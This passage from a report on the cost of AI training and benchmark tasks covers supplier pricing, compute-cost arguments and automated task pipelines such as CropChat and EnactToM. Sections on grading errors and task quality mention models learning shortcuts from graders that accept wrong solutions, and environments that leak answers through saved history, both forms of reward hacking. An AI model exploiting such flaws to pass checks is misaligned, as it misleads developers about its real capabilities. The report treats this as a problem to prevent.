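Huxiu reports that sellers base a quote on what an expert usually earns for similar work and how long the task will take, then add the cost of writing criteria, building the environment and checking for errors. A rubric with forty or fifty criteria, or sometimes more than a hundred, raises the price.

*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays The Information's report on a financial document about Mercor, a large supplier of expert work to AI companies. According to that report, Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

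If the same share applied to agentic tasks, workers would receive $133 to $1,333 of a price between $200 and $2,000. AITraining.jobs, a site that collects job advertisements, gives a median of $50 an hour for AI training work (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026), so the payment would cover about 3 to 27 hours. OSWorld's 4.4 hours per task and TheAgentCompany's 17.1 fall in this range. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each FrontierCode task, which is above the range. The conversion is rough because Mercor sells many kinds of expert work and software engineers often earn more than $50 an hour.

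Some sellers may charge less than their tasks cost to build. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic buys from more than a dozen companies partly to turn environments into a commodity. They also think the competition attracts investors whose money subsidises prices. Most of these sellers have fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers.

**Exclusive use.** Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that a task costs four to five times as much if only one customer can have it. A seller who charges $400 for shared use would charge $1,600 to $2,000 for exclusive use of the same task. Exclusivity can therefore make the prices of two tasks that took equal work to build differ by nearly as much as the whole reported range.

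The premium makes sense because a seller can spread the cost of a shared task over several customers. A Mercor vice-president told Huxiu that some datasets are designed with one laboratory for its use alone, while others are sold to several buyers to cover the cost of expert time, software and review. The seller can't keep selling the same material to the same customer, though. A buyer may turn 100,000 items into 300,000 by varying them, and will then want something new.

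**Urgency and bulk.** One founder said the large suppliers appeal to buyers because "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a project faster than an AI company can hire. Companies pay for that speed, though some are trying to stop. OpenAI is building its own human data team, which will save it the suppliers' margins. Barber and Denain add that in-house work also keeps training priorities secret. A large order should lower the cost per task by spreading fixed costs over more tasks (the F/N term of the bookkeeping identity). A contract of $300,000 to $500,000, the size one researcher had seen, would buy between 150 and 2,500 tasks at the reported prices.

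Subcontractors can also take some of the buyer's money before it reaches the person who does the work. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a second report from November, describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through several subcontractors until the work paid 1.5 to 3 yuan per item, less than 50 cents. The first 5% of the items were carefully labelled and the rest were padding. Buyers respond by training a model with and without a supplier's data, and they blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't help.

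### What limits quality

Barber and Denain's interviewees most often named resistance to gaming as the mark of a good task. One founder said that it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader for shortcuts. These checks count toward v in the bookkeeping identity, and a buyer who sees only the finished task can't easily tell how many there were.

Buyers also care about difficulty, because comparing a model's attempts gives no training signal if they all succeed or all fail. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that truly solves a task 2% of the time has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts and a 92% chance in 128. Buyers also want a range of difficulties, and may drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Sellers therefore have to calibrate tasks against models that keep improving.

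The main bottleneck was keeping quality up while producing more. One founder said that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Another interviewee worried about contractors secretly using a language model to do the work. A researcher complained that people also use AI to produce buggy replicas of websites, which are useless for training. In November, Mercor's vice-president told Huxiu that finding experts had become hard too, because buyers now want people who have done a particular job in particular software.

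One founder said the company's revenue was limited only by how many good tasks it could produce. In such a market, a good task can sell for well above its cost until other sellers learn to make similar ones.

### The argument against cheap tasks

Mechanize, a company that sells software engineering tasks, argues that AI companies should pay more for them. Training uses compute each time the model attempts a task, so a poor task wastes compute worth far more than its purchase price. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) calculates how much.

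They value compute at $15 per million output tokens, the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4. They assume that each training run makes 64 attempts per task, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1, and that each task is used in five runs. The table applies these assumptions to the three attempt lengths they mention.

| Tokens per attempt | One attempt | 64 attempts | Five training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
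| 20,000 (SWE-bench Verified) | $0.30 | $19 | $96 |
| 100,000 (leading training tasks, August 2025) | $1.50 | $96 | $480 |
| 500,000 (expected a year later) | $7.50 | $480 | $2,400 |

Erdil and colleagues conclude that spending much less than $500 on a task was already inefficient, and that companies would soon spend a few thousand dollars on each. They compare a $100 task that uses $2,400 of computing to cheap tires on a Ferrari.

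The arithmetic shows that better tasks can be worth buying, but not that a task should cost as much as its computing. If a company spends c on computing for each task and d on buying it, a budget B covers B/(c + d) tasks. With c at $2,400, raising d from $100 to $600 reduces the number of tasks by 17%, so the more expensive tasks are a better purchase if each teaches the model at least 20% more. With c at $240, the same increase reduces the number by 60%, and each task would have to teach about two and a half times as much. The right price depends on how quickly extra spending improves a task, which Erdil and colleagues don't measure.

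Mechanize's estimate of computing costs is also disputed. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, put the cost for a hard software task at $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. In a later discussion, the post's writer agreed with Mechanize's general direction but thought the company overstated spending on the average environment within a year, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. The writer reasoned that many training tasks are small, that token prices are much higher than the cost of the computing, and that a company can increase its computing faster than its supply of good environments. The writer found high spending on a few excellent environments more believable. One reader argued instead that $10 to $1,000 was too low by a factor of 10 to 100.

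Part of the disagreement is about what computing costs an AI company. The SemiAnalysis analysts in 許's account put Anthropic's margin on API tokens at 85% or more. At an 85% margin, computing that would sell for $2,400 costs the company about $360. Erdil and colleagues use the selling price because a company can't rent out its machines while it trains on them. The selling price is the right measure when customers would buy all the spare capacity, but otherwise the lower figure is closer to the real cost.

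Mechanize profits if buyers accept its argument, and the article ends by recruiting engineers to build such tasks. Barber and Denain cite the $2,400 as Mechanize's estimate, so their article isn't independent confirmation. Their own range of $200 to $2,000, five months after the forecast, was mostly below "a few thousand dollars". Prices above $10,000 in July 2026 show that companies do pay that much for the best coding tasks, as the Redwood Research writer also expected.

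### Training tasks and test tasks

For work of the same length, a test task should usually cost more than a training task. For example, METR's bounty of $3,000 for a ten-hour test task was above the usual price range for training tasks.

Test tasks can cost more than training tasks partly because they must be kept secret. A seller can offer the same training tasks to several AI companies, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* describes standardised datasets sold this way. A test task loses its value once a company has trained on it, so the evaluator has to pay for exclusive use or build it privately. Even a private test may resemble the training material. Mercor wrote 1,928 tasks to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models and reported that the model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16% to 27%. Those 480 tasks, a fifth of the 2,408 in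 total, could not also be used for training.

Proving that a task can be solved also costs more for a benchmark. Buyers of training tasks can often rely on the model's own occasional successes and discard tasks it never solves. The most useful benchmark tasks are those no system can solve yet, so a person has to show that they are possible. Timing people on the tasks adds to the cost. METR's human baselines cost about $1,800 for each of its longer tasks, nearly as much as the top of the ordinary price range for a whole training task. A $2,000 task with baselines at that rate would cost about $3,800.

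Training tolerates some grading errors better than testing does. If a grader wrongly rejects some good solutions, a model in training learns more slowly, whereas a benchmark score comes out too low. Wrongly accepted solutions are more dangerous in training, because the model learns to repeat the shortcuts they used. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the training environments released with Xiaomi's MiMo v2.6 leaked information through the project's saved history. Such leaks need fixing before anyone trains on the task.

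Training needs far more tasks than evaluation, which limits what a company can spend on each one. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, according to Kourabi and Patel. Buying that many would cost about $5 million at $200 each and $49 million at $2,000 each. Terminal-Bench 3.0 had 74 tasks, so its makers could put much more work into each one.

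## What automation removes from the cost

To produce thousands of tasks, developers have built pipelines in which language models do most of the construction. In the bookkeeping identity, such a pipeline lowers the costs of authoring a candidate (a), building its environment (e) and checking it (v). It raises F, because someone has to write the pipeline, and does not change the cost of timing people (k·b).

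### From a developer's log to a finished task

Lu and colleagues built CropChat, a benchmark of 242 tasks, from records of programmers working with coding agents. The records were free. The programmers had installed software that saved each conversation with an agent and took a snapshot of the project at every commit. Each snapshot also listed the conversations open at that moment, including ones unrelated to the code.

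| Stage | Who or what does the work | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Collect logs | Recording software on developers' machines | 5,851 conversations |
| Group related commits | Fixed rules | 2,708 clusters |
| Remove unrelated conversations | A language model, voting three times | 1,367 clusters |
| Find single pieces of work | A language model, run twice, then fixed rules | 338 episodes |
| Build the environment | An agent, with automatic checks | 337 environments |
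| Write instructions and a quality rubric | An agent, with other models as reviewers | 275 tasks |
| Write and correct the tests | An agent, with a second agent attempting the task | 242 tasks |

The fixed rules drop conversations with unsuitable licences or unreadable transcripts, then group neighbouring commits into clusters if they are at most 24 hours apart and share a conversation. A cheap model reads each conversation alongside the code changes, and the pipeline keeps the conversation only if the model votes three times that it contributed. Two separate runs then divide each cluster into episodes, each with one engineering goal. The pipeline keeps an episode only if both runs choose the same first and last commit. This rule removed 159 episodes that only one run had proposed.

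An agent writes a Docker recipe for the environment, helped by logs that show which command-line tools the developer used, including tools that the project's files don't list. A program confirms that each proposed tool appears in the log, then tests the environment with the network switched off, on the code both before and after the change. The pipeline reused an environment from the same project for 182 of the 338 episodes. The agent built the other 156, 138 of them at the first attempt, and gave up on only one.

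Writing the instructions takes more interpretation. In one case, a developer asked an agent to think harder about a website's page of posts. The agent listed several faults, and the developer answered "fix them all". The pipeline's authoring agent had to turn this exchange into six exact requirements, including that the page links show a gap on both sides of the current page. In 88% of the tasks that Lu and colleagues built, the instructions depend on something the developer said after the opening message. Another model checks the draft instructions for missing requirements and for hints that give away the developer's solution, and 27 tasks failed this check. The pipeline dropped 34 more because the developer's own code didn't meet the quality rubric.

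The authoring agent also makes mutants, which are copies of the reference solution with one requirement deliberately broken. A different agent writes the tests without seeing the mutants. The reference solution must pass the tests three times, and the original code and every mutant must fail them. The first versions of the tests missed 271 of 1,307 mutants (21%). In one task, a web server was supposed to admit everyone if its list of permitted addresses was empty, but the mutant also did so if the list contained only address ranges. All the lists in the first tests mixed single addresses with ranges, so the tests missed the fault until the agent added a list of only ranges.

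In the last step, an agent attempts the task from the instructions alone. The agent that wrote the tests reads this solution and decides whether it is correct. If the test results don't match its decision, it rewrites the tests. The pipeline dropped 33 tasks during test writing, 18 of them because the reference solution contradicted the instructions.

### Where the computing goes

Each accepted CropChat task took 18.2 million input tokens, 0.17 million output tokens and 1.77 "worker hours". The workers are computer processes, and so many ran in parallel that the recorded stages took 44 hours in total. Lu and colleagues compare the 1.77 hours with the more than 40 hours that maintainers spent on each FrontierCode task, but the worker hours are machine time and the maintainers' hours are the time of scarce experts.

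The cost in dollars depends on token prices. About 90% of the input was text that the model had already processed and stored, and providers charge less for such text. At hypothetical prices of $0.30 per million stored tokens, $3 per million other input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a task would cost about $13. This estimate leaves out the first round of model votes, for which Lu and colleagues have no token records.

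| Stage | Share of tokens | Median machine time per candidate | Candidates lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding episodes | 7.1% | – | – |
| Environment | 2.5% | 3.8 minutes | 1 of 338 |
| Instructions and rubric | 32.1% | 14.3 minutes | 62 of 337 |
| Tests | 58.2% | 45.7 minutes | 33 of 275 |

Environments were so cheap partly because the conversations with coding agents are recent, so the software they used probably still installs, unlike the 2015 Python projects in SWE-bench. The projects are also small, with a median of 21,800 lines of code compared with an average of 438,000 in SWE-bench. Environment building can still be the main cost elsewhere, as it was in daVinci-Env at $19.66 per task, and CropChat has no environment like TheAgentCompany's simulated office.

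Tests account for the larger share because it is hard to specify a correct solution. On 30 tasks whose tests needed correcting, Lu and colleagues found that the full procedure used 6.4 times as many tokens as a single attempt at writing tests. The single attempt produced tests that passed the basic checks on 21 of the 30 tasks and caught every mutant on only 10.

Lu and colleagues then had a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, judge two weaker models' solutions to these 30 tasks, and compared its judgements with the test results.

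| Tests | Correct solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CropChat, first attempt | 68–81% | 8–13% |
| CropChat, after correction | 34–49% | 24–30% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33% | 40% |
| DeepSWE, written by engineers | 28% | 20% |

The corrections cut false rejections by half for one model and by about two-fifths for the other, but they roughly tripled false acceptances for the first and more than doubled them for the second. The 30 tasks are probably harder to test than the rest of CropChat, because the pipeline had to change their tests. The SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE rows cover 50 tasks each and only one of the two models, so the comparison is approximate.

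Errors of this size can distort a comparison between systems. GPT-6 Astra judged that one model solved 50 of 87 attempts and the other 47. The corrected tests passed 42 and 36, which doubles the gap from three solutions to six. With so few attempts this could be chance, but the tests rejected correct solutions from one model more often than from the other.

Part of the problem is that one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fills every agent role. If the agent that writes the tests misreads a requirement, it will probably misread the blind solution in the same way, and its opinion will match its faulty tests. Using a different model as the reviewer would be an inexpensive improvement.

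### The price of a generated task and of an accepted one

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures on how rejection raises the cost of a task. The benchmark tests whether AI agents in a simulated house act on what their teammates know. Each agent has private information, can enter only some of the rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in but be able to message only one teammate.

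Each attempt to generate a task costs about $0.52. The cost rises to $0.74 per task that passes the generation stage and $9.70 per task in the final benchmark. About 70% of attempts therefore pass the generation stage, but only one in 13 of the resulting tasks reaches the benchmark. The 300 benchmark tasks cost roughly $2,900 in total, compared with the $222 that a budget based on the $0.74 figure would allow.

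The checks that reject the other 12 are unusually strong. The generating agent first writes the goal in a formal planning language, and a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches it. Two language models score each task on eight criteria and must both approve it. Then agents attempt the task with all private information revealed, and the pipeline rejects the task if they fail. When Juneja and colleagues left out this trial, 51% of the generated tasks were unsolvable even with full information. The planning program has access to all private information, so its plan shows that a solution exists but not that agents with partial information could find it.

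Software tasks rarely allow such a proof. A simulated house has a fixed list of objects and actions that a program can search, but no similar list covers all the ways to repair a bug. CropChat therefore needs mutants and a blind attempt.

The EnactToM pipeline also keeps only tasks that a test model fails under normal conditions. This makes the benchmark harder, but it means low scores partly result from how the pipeline chose the tasks. On the hard half of the benchmark, none of seven models solved any task in all three runs.

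Tasks in real applications cost more. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu et al., 2026) reports $35 to $40 and one to two hours per accepted task. In its 40 tasks, an AI assistant works with a calendar, email, notes, reminders and a browser. People wrote a short hint for each scenario, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned it into instructions, a starting environment, an expected result and a program that checks the result. A separate agent rebuilt each environment twice from a clean state and compared the two copies. It scored each task out of 100 and returned those below 80 for repair, an average of 2.67 times per task.

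People then reviewed every accepted task for realism, clarity and a correct expected result. If the $35 to $40 covers only the models, an hour of review at $75 would roughly triple the cost per task, to about $112. Liang and colleagues call the result a pilot and say they stopped at 40 tasks because the time and model fees were substantial. At the reported rate, those 40 tasks cost $1,400 to $1,600.

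The agent that checks a STAGE-Claw task never attempts it, so the automatic check can't show that the instructions are sufficient. Liang and colleagues later found some evidence that they are when they tested 11 models. The best model scored above 60 out of 100 on 80% of the tasks at the first attempt.

### Labels for half a cent

Other automated tools check tasks that already exist. SPICE, the labeller that Bhatia and colleagues built after their seven weeks of manual review, imitates the reviewers of SWE-bench Verified. Labelling 1,000 tasks with it costs $5.10, compared with an estimated $100,000 by hand. Of the $5.10, $0.11 is for GPT-4o mini to rate the clarity of each issue, and $4.99 is for DeepSeek's R1 to rate the tests, using a coding assistant that maps the repository. Each rating is the majority result of three runs. Labelling 1,000 tasks takes about 25 hours of computing, compared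 with 1,333 hours of work by engineers.

On 110 tasks, SPICE's clarity labels matched the majority of OpenAI's reviewers 87.3% of the time, and its test labels matched 68.5% of the time. Overall, it was 67% accurate in identifying unsolvable tasks. When Bhatia's team reviewed 48 tasks, they agreed with 93.5% of SPICE's clarity labels and 60% of its test labels. The reviewers in both comparisons often disagreed among themselves, so some of SPICE's apparent errors may be reviewer errors.

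The effect of these errors on a finished benchmark depends on how many candidates are flawed. The 67% figure doesn't separate missed flaws from false alarms, so the table assumes that SPICE misjudges 33% of flawed tasks and 33% of sound ones. The last column uses the rates of Aggarwal and Hu's newer check, which caught 89% of overly strict tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of sound ones. Applying these rates to all flaws is optimistic, because the check detects only overly strict tasks.

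| Flawed tasks among 1,000 candidates | Accepted by SPICE | Flawed share of those | Flawed share with the newer check's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 636 | 5% | 1% |
| 300 | 568 | 17% | 5% |
| 500 | 500 | 33% | 10% |
| 683 (OpenAI's rejection rate) | 438 | 51% | 20% |

With candidates like those OpenAI reviewed, SPICE alone would produce a benchmark in which about half the tasks are flawed. Bhatia and colleagues found that the tool tends to be too strict, for instance by rejecting simple but valid tests. But strictness doesn't lower the share of flawed tasks if overall accuracy stays at 67%. A version that caught 80% of the flawed tasks (last row) would keep only 39% of the sound ones, and just over half of the accepted tasks would still be flawed.

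SPICE could still save money by removing candidates before people review the rest. Suppose that human review costs $100 per candidate and makes no mistakes, and that 683 of 1,000 candidates are flawed. Reviewing all of them costs $100,000 and yields 317 sound tasks, or about $315 each. Reviewing only the 438 that SPICE accepts costs $43,800 and yields 212 sound tasks, or about $207 each. But SPICE also discards 105 sound tasks, which wastes the money spent producing them. The saving disappears once a candidate costs more than about $70 to produce. The filter therefore suits issues from GitHub far better than tasks that engineers write by hand.

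The clarity labels are the cheaper and more accurate half of the tool. They need only the issue text, so a team can generate them before building any environments.

### What people still do

Human work in these pipelines is small but concentrated in particular places.

| Benchmark | Model cost per accepted task | Human checks |
|---|---|---|
| CropChat | About $13 at the invented prices | Developers audited 28 tasks from a sister benchmark |
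| EnactToM | $9.70 | Manual ratings of 50 tasks to set the judges' thresholds, and a check of 50 finished tasks |
| STAGE-Claw | $35–40, possibly including the review | People wrote the 40 hints and reviewed every task |

The sister benchmark, CropEnterprise, has 56 tasks that the same pipeline made from a company's private code. Four engineers who had written the original code audited half of the tasks, with two engineers on each. Both engineers accepted the boundaries and the chosen conversations for 89% of the audited tasks. The engineers accepted the instructions in every review that got that far, and they endorsed at least 97% of the quality criteria.

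This is strong evidence that models can reconstruct what a developer meant. But the audit covered only the quality rubrics, not the tests, which had used most of the computing and had the high error rates in the comparison above. The engineers also already knew the code, so they could have overlooked a detail that an outsider would need.

Engineers repairing SWE-Bench Pro took about two hours per flagged task, or $150 at $75 an hour. Spending the same time checking each CropChat task's tests by hand would cost more than ten times as much as the models did. The total of $163 per task would still be about 5% of the $3,000 that 40 hours of a maintainer's time costs at the same wage.

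The saving is much smaller for a benchmark that reports results in human hours. METR's baselines cost about $1,800 for each longer task. Including them, a task built by people costs $4,800 and one from a pipeline with human review costs about $1,960, so automation removes about 59% of the total instead of 95%. These figures come from different kinds of work, and an automated pipeline may not be able to produce the longer tasks.

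### Which tasks the pipelines produce

CropChat's tasks are large by the standards of earlier coding benchmarks. Lu and colleagues compare the size of the reference solutions, leaving out test code.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Projects | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 | 7 |
| SWE-bench-Live | 1,000 | 156 | 24 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 11 | 94 |
| CropChat | 242 | 61 | 337 |

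SWE-bench-Live, like the original SWE-bench, uses GitHub issues and the fixes that resolved them. Comparing this source with development logs suggests that issues give many tasks from many projects, but mostly small changes. Development logs give larger changes because they cover everything a programmer did towards a goal.

However, lines of code are a poor guide to human time, especially when an agent wrote many of them. The tested agents' median attempt took 4 to 20 minutes, depending on the model and the software around it. STAGE-Claw's tasks took models 3 to 15 minutes on average. Neither benchmark shows that an automated pipeline can produce the multi-day tasks that METR needs to measure a 27-hour horizon.

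The sources also limit which tasks the pipelines can produce. A log contains only work that a developer, usually with an agent's help, has already finished. CropChat's rules exclude changes of more than 5,000 lines, work spread over more than five conversations, and anything that needs outside accounts or special hardware. These exclusions make tasks easier to run and grade, but they remove much of the work that makes long projects difficult. The tasks are also spread unevenly across projects, with 32% coming from just two.

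The best combination of model and software solved 39.3% of CropChat tasks at the first attempt, and 26% of the tasks went unsolved in all 36 attempts. The reference solution passes the tests for each of these unsolved tasks, so each is solvable in the weak sense. The scores alone can't show how many of them are difficult and how many have tests that accept little except the developer's own approach.

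These limits matter less for companies that want to compare coding agents on their own projects. Their logs already contain the kind of work they care about, and their private code is less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. CropEnterprise produced 56 such tasks from two months of records. These companies can now build tasks cheaply, provided that someone familiar with the code checks a sample of the tests.

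### Evaluations designed by AI

In all of these pipelines, people decided what to measure before any model started work, including the source of the tasks, the rules for accepting them and the qualities that the judges score. METR tested whether AI systems could do this too, with the evaluation-design task in its November 2026 suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. In another task, models marked philosophical arguments less well than people did.

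Kinniment and colleagues describe the wider problem in the title of METR's report, where they call AI capabilities "getting harder to measure". The result for AI-designed evaluations doesn't contradict the success of the pipelines. A model can turn a finished piece of work into a task because the original code and the developer's messages show what the result should be. Designing an evaluation requires choosing a question worth asking, and there is no existing answer to check that choice against.

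It also means that EnactToM's filtering method would cost much more here. Rejecting 12 of every 13 tasks is affordable when programs and models do it for a few dollars. Suppose instead that a researcher who earns $100 an hour needs two hours to judge each proposed evaluation. If one proposal in 20 were useful, each useful one would cost $4,000 in reading time alone. METR's result suggests that the yield for the public models it tested may be lower than one in 20.
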